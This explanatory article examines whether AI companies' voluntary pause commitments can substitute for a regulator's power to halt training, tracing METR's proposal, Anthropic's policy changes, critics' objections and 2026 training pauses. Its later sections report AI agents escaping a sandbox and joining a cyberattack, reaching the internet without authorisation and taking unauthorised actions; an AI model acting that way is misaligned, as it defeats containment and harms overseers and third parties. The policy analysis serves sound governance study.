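# Can AI companies' voluntary pause commitments replace a regulator's power to halt training?

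## What is a voluntary pause commitment, and what was it meant to do?

A voluntary pause commitment is an AI company's published promise to stop training or releasing models if a model becomes dangerous before matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the first in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, and eight had included some condition for halting development. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, originally proposed the idea. The companies wrote these promises themselves and can rewrite them. People have argued since 2023 over whether such promises can replace a regulator with the legal power to order a halt, or are at most a step towards one.

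Companies give these documents different names. METR originally called them "responsible scaling policies" (RSPs), a name Anthropic still uses for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but the general term is "safety framework". Most of them use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Why stop the training and not just the release?

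A training run is the long computation in which a developer builds a model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the computation adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, usually follows. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Anthropic (2023) estimated in its first policy that someone with the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in refusals for under one percent of the cost of training it.

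The main reason to stop a training run is that a model can be dangerous even if it is never released. Anthropic separated "deployment risks", which arise when people use a model, from "containment risks", which arise from merely possessing one, because somebody might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Keeping a model off the market does not prevent theft. A further reason, according to METR, is that developers can detect and correct some faults, such as a model learning to deceive them, only during training.

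A promise to pause and an authority to halt (a public body's legal power to order a training run stopped, with penalties for refusal) could both stop the same training run, but they differ in who makes the decision. A company that has promised to pause runs the tests, judges the results and decides for itself whether to stop. When a public body has the authority to halt, it makes that decision, and it needs its own access to the facts, through inspection or legally required reports. A promise binds only the company that made it, whereas an order can reach any developer in the jurisdiction, including those that never promised anything. Breaking a promise may lose a company trust, staff or customers, but defying an order is against the law. The public body may well understand the model less than the company does, however, and it may never use its power.

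### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* appeared on 26 September 2023, when METR still went by the name ARC Evals. Anthropic had published its own policy a few days earlier, with METR's help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. METR wanted each developer to settle five things in advance:

- Limits: which test results would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
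- Protections: which safeguards the company needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how it will catch the warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and the safeguards cannot improve quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the company does what it promised, and what keeps it from changing the policy in haste or out of sight.

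METR uses "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable by any route, including better tools and fine-tuning, so a pause in this sense covers more than large training runs.

In the worked example, a company sets its limit at a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through biological weapons protocols that now require an expert. If tests show that a model has this ability, the company must ensure that no user, inside or outside the firm, can get such help from it, and must be confident that nobody can steal the weights. If the company cannot prevent misuse, it may not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and pause development of further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A company that can prevent both can continue, and METR expected the same abilities to benefit medical research.

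In this example, the company pauses development because its computer security is too weak. Nobody has to prove that the model would cause a catastrophe, and the company knows what it must fix to resume. METR also foresaw harder cases, such as an AI that could cause human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and so quickly lead to an AI that could. Adequate protection might then require scientific advances that nobody can schedule, so a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

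A voluntary pause commitment depends on its tests. METR admitted that the science of testing was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that would catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

METR chose the conditional form partly to win over people who disagreed about the danger. People who want a moratorium would get a halt if dangerous abilities appeared, and those who think the worry is premature would give up nothing if they never did. The commitments were also meant to get companies to put more effort into security. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, argued that a company's leaders tend to treat safety and security as a side activity until they see that missing safeguards could delay the next model. Chris Painter is not a neutral source, since he is METR's policy director and advises companies on these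 policies, but he reported seeing them draw staff and money into security work, a benefit that doesn't depend on any company ever pausing.

### What METR wrote about regulation, and when

METR now says near the top of its page that voluntary commitments will probably be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It describes the policies as a first step that safety-minded companies could take on their own, and says it does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

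The opening of the September text had neither statement. A linkpost from the time, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, preserves the earlier wording, in which METR called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe and "a pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and business as usual. METR explains in a footnote that it edited the passage on 26 October 2023 because readers worried that it would seem to be offering the policies as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate worldwide pause. METR also toned down another sentence. In September, adopting a policy was supposed to signal that a developer "will in fact" recognise when scaling has become too dangerous; after the edit, it should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so.

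This looks more like a correction of emphasis than a change of mind. The September text already called voluntary policies a "testbed" for later regulation, to find out which tests work and which safeguards belong with which abilities. But it did not say plainly that the companies' promises would be insufficient, which is what a legislator skimming the page most needed to read.

### Christiano's condition

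Two days before the edit, Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with many of the ideas in its proposal, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary action was not enough. He thought some developers would never adopt a policy, oversight of the rest would be poor, and the public should demand more safety than companies will volunteer.

He supported the policies because he thought they made regulation more likely. In his view, they show lawmakers what companies already do, give critics something definite to attack, make the idea that development may have to stop more respectable, and build procedures and experience that a regulator would need anyway. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had believed the policies made regulation harder. This concession means that much of his support depended on a forecast about politics, a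 field in which he said he was not an expert. He was relying on his impression that people who knew policy better broadly agreed.

Christiano also suggested that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called this figure wild, since even near-perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", so his estimate assumes regulation as well as action by companies. Even with a tenfold cut, he wrote, people could reasonably object to calling it "responsible" when private companies cause a one percent risk of extinction.

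Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR with the framing, wrote in 2023 that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately under global regulation. He supported the policies as a compromise that people with other views could accept. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

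### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply with its own safety rules. It withdrew that promise in 2026. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication.

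Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computation that accounts for better training techniques. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the real danger level. A model just below the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next, reaching two-thirds of the danger level, so in principle training could never pass that level between tests. But the margin depends on how well anyone can locate the danger level, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

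If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and analyse the model. If it judged the test too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume. If it judged the model close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights immediately and senior managers would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which is a serious commitment because the company depends on investment.

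No outsider had the power to decide at any of these points. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. Its chief executive described the policies as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023.

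Other companies adopted the same structure but made different promises. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk from low to critical. Only models that scored "high" or below with safeguards in place "can be developed further", while release required "medium" or below. A model judged too risky to release could therefore still be developed. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option would cost the company much less. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote only that its response plan "may involve" a hold. METR later compared companies' policies and found that Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting release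 but not development.

The broadest promise came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. "In the extreme", they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

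The wording appears to cover training as firmly as a law might, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed them. The commitments create no inspector or penalty, though the signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments and others take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence.

Several people who welcomed the agreement saw it as a first step. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

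### Three claims that need different evidence

People often confuse three claims about these policies: that they lead to binding rules, that they make binding rules unnecessary, and that they delay binding rules.

Christiano predicted that voluntary commitments would lead to binding rules, and METR's hope for a testbed depends on that forecast. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a similar argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), calling good policies "basically necessary as a first step". Laws that adopt the companies' thresholds and tests would support the forecast, though such laws might have passed without the commitments.

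METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and Amodei all denied in 2023 that the policies make binding rules unnecessary, so refuting that claim does not refute their position. But a legislature can act on the claim even if no one has defended it. Defending it would require showing that companies stop when stopping is expensive, and that developers who made no commitment pose little danger.

A similar fear of delay led METR's readers to complain in October 2023. Karnofsky addressed the concern that governments might see the policies as sufficient and hold back, or write them into law in place of something more ambitious. He thought the risk was fairly low and worth taking. Delay would not prove Christiano's forecast wrong either, because a legislature can rely on the companies' promises for years and then enact them as law.

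## Why do critics say such a commitment will not hold?

Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter management of AI risks, wrote one of the most detailed early critiques in 2023, soon after METR published its proposal. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and was helping to draft standards for AI. He thought METR and Anthropic had skipped the basic steps of risk management and so had made promises that outsiders could not check. He and other critics raised four main objections.

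### Nobody can say what "unlikely" means

Risk managers in other industries first decide how much harm they will accept and at what probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. METR and Anthropic started from a model's abilities instead, and gave no figure for the risk that remains after safeguards.

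Campos's main example comes from Anthropic's first policy, in which the company wrote that a level 3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world and "unlikely" to defeat even simple measures to stop it stealing its own weights. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found the two higher figures alarming. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders cannot tell whether the company judged badly or was unlucky, so they cannot show that it broke its promise.

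An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities. Campos answered that nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and improved their estimates by making them. He wanted forecasters and risk experts to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal a level 3 model. In his own first attempt, forecasters and researchers he knew put the yearly chance that such a model would cause human extinction at up to 5 percent. This was an informal poll, and no ordinary experience could confirm or refute the figure, so including a number would make the promise more precise but still hard to check.

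Anthropic's later experience supports the objection more than the reply. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The headings of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still use terms such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

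### The company judges its own case

Campos argued that a company should not be the one to decide whether to increase catastrophic risks for everyone else. He wanted an independent body to choose the people who assess those risks. A reader who replied to Evan Hubinger's defence of the policies argued that a company which pauses "until" it believes its models are safe still faces competitive pressure to avoid pausing and to resume early.

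Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on its current policy, later described this pressure. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. But in the same month Anthropic wrote that ruling out one threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold.

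A company's promise to pause if its tests find danger can weaken those tests, because the more the company would lose by pausing, the more it gains from finding no danger. A company facing a regulator would have the same incentive, but the regulator would make the final decision on whether to halt training.

Hubinger wanted companies to commit to outside auditors. He also thought testers could reliably measure a model's abilities, as long as they first trained it further to bring out hidden ones. Another reader objected that new techniques and tools keep drawing unexpected abilities out of existing models. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim.

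### The competitor clause excuses anyone who feels safer than their rivals

METR suggested that companies write an exception into their policies. A company could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including campaigning for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR reasoned that without this exception, cautious companies might slow down while careless ones went as fast as they could, which could leave the world worse off.

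Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it made the commitment ineffective. He argued that no company regards itself as the villain. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would each say they had to stay at the frontier to solve the safety problem, and Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. He also doubted that telling the government would restrain anyone, since a government alert enough to respond would not have left the matter to a company.

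METR was right about the problem, but Campos was also right about the drawback of its solution. The clause makes a promise to pause weakest in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The clause also depended on a public admission of danger having some effect. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that the wording was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would reveal danger and how willing policymakers would be to act. He expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. Invoking the clause during that period would probably not alarm anyone.

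### The company can rewrite the policy

Defenders of the early policies often described them as first versions that companies would make more ambitious. Campos asked for an example of any industry that had made its policies more ambitious within five years. He wrote that aviation had done so, but over decades and after many crashes.

Anthropic had a plausible reason for each change it made to its policy before 2026, but it did not need an outsider to approve any of them. It added thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research, and new internal reports. It also loosened several rules, as the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin in its tests because the science could not support such a precise figure. In March 2025 it gave up its commitment to define the tests for each safety level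 before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users getting past its safeguards.

Karnofsky rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time, noting that the 2026 rewrite took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. He also argued that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to spend effort on the wrong protections. Both points are fair, but the delay he described came from the company's own governance, and a regulator's rule would not depend on that governance.

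### Campos's remedies and Hubinger's defence

Campos proposed changing the name to "Voluntary Safety Commitments", because "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue and that it is responsible. Each company would state at the start of its policy that it had made the commitments alone and in a race, could not show that they were enough, and did not recommend them as public policy. It would refer readers to a second document describing stricter rules that would be enough. It would promise to follow them if every lab above a certain size did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government gave permission under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

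This last remedy also depends on what rivals do. METR would have a company follow its limits until it decides that its rivals have made doing so too dangerous, whereas Campos would not have a company promise the strict limits until all the large labs are bound. A single company would promise less under Campos's proposal, but its promises would more accurately reflect what it will do alone.

Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but he thought Campos had neglected the real disagreement, which was whether those policies would make better laws easier to pass. In his plan, companies first promise to stop when their models reach certain levels of ability, and governments then turn those promises into law. By the time models might be able to seize control from humans, researchers would have learned to inspect a model's workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving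 them. The law would then require any model that might be capable of seizing control to pass such an inspection. A company whose model could not pass would have to stop scaling and put its resources into understanding its models.

Hubinger considered this the most workable route to a pause. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition for ending it, and a policy can state that condition. Companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so they will accept limits on models that do not exist yet. He also thought governments were good at forcing the last fifth of an industry to meet a standard the rest had already accepted.

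Hubinger's plan depends on lawmakers having time to legislate repeatedly. He expected them to have many more opportunities to do so, but Campos expected serious risks to arrive before they could correct a weak first law. California, New York and the EU have since required developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring a pause.

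### Anthropic drops the promise

The clearest test of the critics' view came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. It had already widened the exception that allowed it to respond to competitors. The 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced how version 2 extended the exception in October 2024. A footnote now covered ordinary competition, letting the company lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would then have to invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

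Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the general promise to pause. It also reduces protection against theft by state-backed hackers, which the old policy had planned for more capable models, to a recommendation for the whole industry. The company still promises to maintain its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on users who want exemptions, and security controls.

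Anthropic also promises to "delay AI development and deployment" in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation METR and Campos had argued about.

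Anthropic replaced the general promise with two kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, covers released models and some internal ones, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic itself judged that it had met one of these goals before the January 2027 deadline. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026.

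Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer if all developers paused but none wants to pause alone. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone.

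Karnofsky thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he did not regard the race as a coordination problem. A mutual promise might be enough if every company would stop as long as the others did, but somebody has to be able to compel any company that would carry on regardless.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause even where the policy did not require it to, and in the current version, from July, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to the company. Other changes gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic also narrowed its commitment to share fully unredacted Risk Reports internally, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

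The outside reviews partly answer the objection that the company judges its own case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but, contrary to Anthropic's assessment, found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In 2023, nobody outside Anthropic could have published that disagreement with comparable access to its data. But METR can only report its findings, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publication could help other developers move faster.

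### Had Anthropic really promised to pause?

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the policies. He said they were meant to push companies to build safeguards, try out practices that regulators might adopt, and build agreement about the risks. His 2023 writings fit this account fairly well, since they discussed exceptions for competitors and treated regulation as the aim.

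Critics answered that Anthropic's staff had given a different impression. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, but accepted that this impression had been easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

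The written policy supports the critics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but stated only in a footnote that the commitment depended on what competitors did.

Williams and Freund, who work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI but were giving their own views, disliked the change at first and then came to see it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their promises without adding any transparency. They also argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a promise it would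 not have kept. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models. They concluded that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

### Which of Campos's predictions came true?

The evidence is mixed on Campos's expectation that the policies would do harm by default. Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards and has kept them, and Karnofsky, who has a stake in the matter, credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on them. Anthropic has also been more candid than Campos expected. It now writes that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Its promises to delay resemble his conditional one, but they lack any enforcement, and the company has kept the policy name he objected to.

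He was right that a promise conditional on competitors would not last, although it failed differently than he described. Anthropic never invoked the competitor clause, but based a new policy on the reasoning behind it before any rival had forced the choice. He was also right to doubt that companies would raise their ambitions over time without government intervention, since Anthropic turned its most demanding requirements into advice.

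The timing strengthens his case. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on the progress it expects from future models. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company plans at that point to keep comprehensive records of its development work, do ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour and produce externally reviewed reports. The old policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet its security requirements in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down just as severely. The definitions have changed, so the comparison is inexact, but if Anthropic had not dropped the promise, it would probably have had to choose within nine months between pausing, using the competitor clause and rewriting the policy. Later in November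 the company did pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so giving up the promise did not stop it from holding models back.

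## Have companies kept their commitments, and have any paused?

Before the summer of 2026, outside assessors had hardly any pauses to judge, so they mostly scored AI companies' policies and what the companies published about their conduct. Most companies scored badly. OpenAI and Anthropic then halted parts of their training several times within five months, though a published policy appears to have required only one of those halts.

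### Promises to governments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used the commitments' original wording to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives only the staff who need it access to model weights. For each question, a company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed ten months after the rest, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

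The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. In METR's worked example, a company pauses because it cannot protect its weights, so this safeguard matters most for a pause. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report publicly on just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. Some signatories barely develop models of their own. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promise, kept it privately or made one that never suited it. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the commitments, since nobody had set up a way to monitor them. None of the eight was a promise to pause, so the study offers little evidence of whether a company would pause.

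The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025 is easier to check, and it takes less effort to keep than the other Seoul promises. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted only twelve frameworks, though twenty companies had signed. China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu.ai, still had none in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

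### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of those twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers worked at SaferAI, the campaigning nonprofit, and took their standard from an earlier paper led by one of them, Campos. That standard is based partly on aviation and nuclear power, and they accepted that a young industry might score low on it. The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, because a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve documents would score 54 percent, three times the median.

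SaferAI says a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot put the required controls in place. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

If a company says only that it "may consider" pausing, nobody can test whether it has kept its word. It complies if it stops training, if it continues, and even if its managers never discuss a pause. Google DeepMind's statement that its response "may involve" a hold has the same problem. If a company instead commits to stop training when a model passes a particular test before a particular safeguard is ready, anyone who knows the test result and the state of the safeguard can tell whether it complied.

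The conditions for a pause are often just as loose. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several judged their risk relative to their competitors, so if every company lowers its standards a little, each can still say it is no worse than the others.

These scores measure only whether a company has written a commitment down. A company with a vague policy might be more likely to stop at a sign of danger than one with a precise policy.

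### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published the latest broad assessment in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering both conduct and policy. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Under its indicators, companies get credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it promoted. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed.

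The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which dropped its general promise in February, and Google DeepMind, which softened its wording on holds. The index recommends that these two companies reverse their retreat on pausing. It does not recommend this to OpenAI or Meta, but urges them to make their thresholds measurable. Later, in August, OpenAI restricted work on a model under its own framework, which suggests that it had not voided its pledge.

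The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, before any of the summer's pauses. In a comment published with the grades, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His comment fits the new policies, which let a company go ahead because its rivals have, better than it fits the delays that followed.

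METR's work at Anthropic benefits from access to internal data. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. These reports have been Anthropic's main form of accountability since it withdrew its general promise to pause, and this one was misleading about one of its own thresholds. METR, an outside organization, caught the problem within about three months, but only because Anthropic had given it access.

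### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and had not started it by 18 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

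OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, a then unreleased model, appear to fulfil a commitment in its Preparedness Framework, but its two-week pause probably had another cause. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune went further and wrote that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. The two-week pause, however, began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's announcement gives both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, but does not say that the framework required any of the halts.

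OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra that met its strictest security rules, but kept a significant number of other jobs paused. This may have fallen short of the framework if it required a full pause, but probably complied if it required development to wait only where safeguards were missing. OpenAI interprets the rule itself, and it said in the same announcement that it would revise the framework.

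Still, this is better evidence for voluntary commitments than the critics might have expected. OpenAI's tests of Astra were inconclusive, but the company acted as if the model might have crossed the threshold, despite the kind of pressure Karnofsky had described at Anthropic. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It now requires expanded monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and estimated that this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

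The improvements did not last. On 20 September another agent in testing got unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI again halted training of its most advanced models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) treated this as a separate pause. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) later described it as OpenAI's September training delay. OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and tested the system further. On 28 September it also delayed the release of a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

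OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, now without internet access during training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 dated the restart to 1 October in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The September pause therefore lasted eleven days at most, and the announcement came three weeks after it ended. The day before the announcement, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had let outsiders look for weaknesses, which many companies would not do, but it had decided without them that restarting was safe.

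### Anthropic's pauses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. After three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions, it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks, it had also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this on 1 September, so the public could not have checked whether the company was pausing while it mattered. Both companies then asked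 METR to review their incidents.

When Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy called for more research and reporting but not for a pause. On 30 November its chief executive disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The two announcements came close together, but Dario Amodei did not mention the threshold when he explained the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. He said that no incident, or credible concern about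 one, had prompted the decision.

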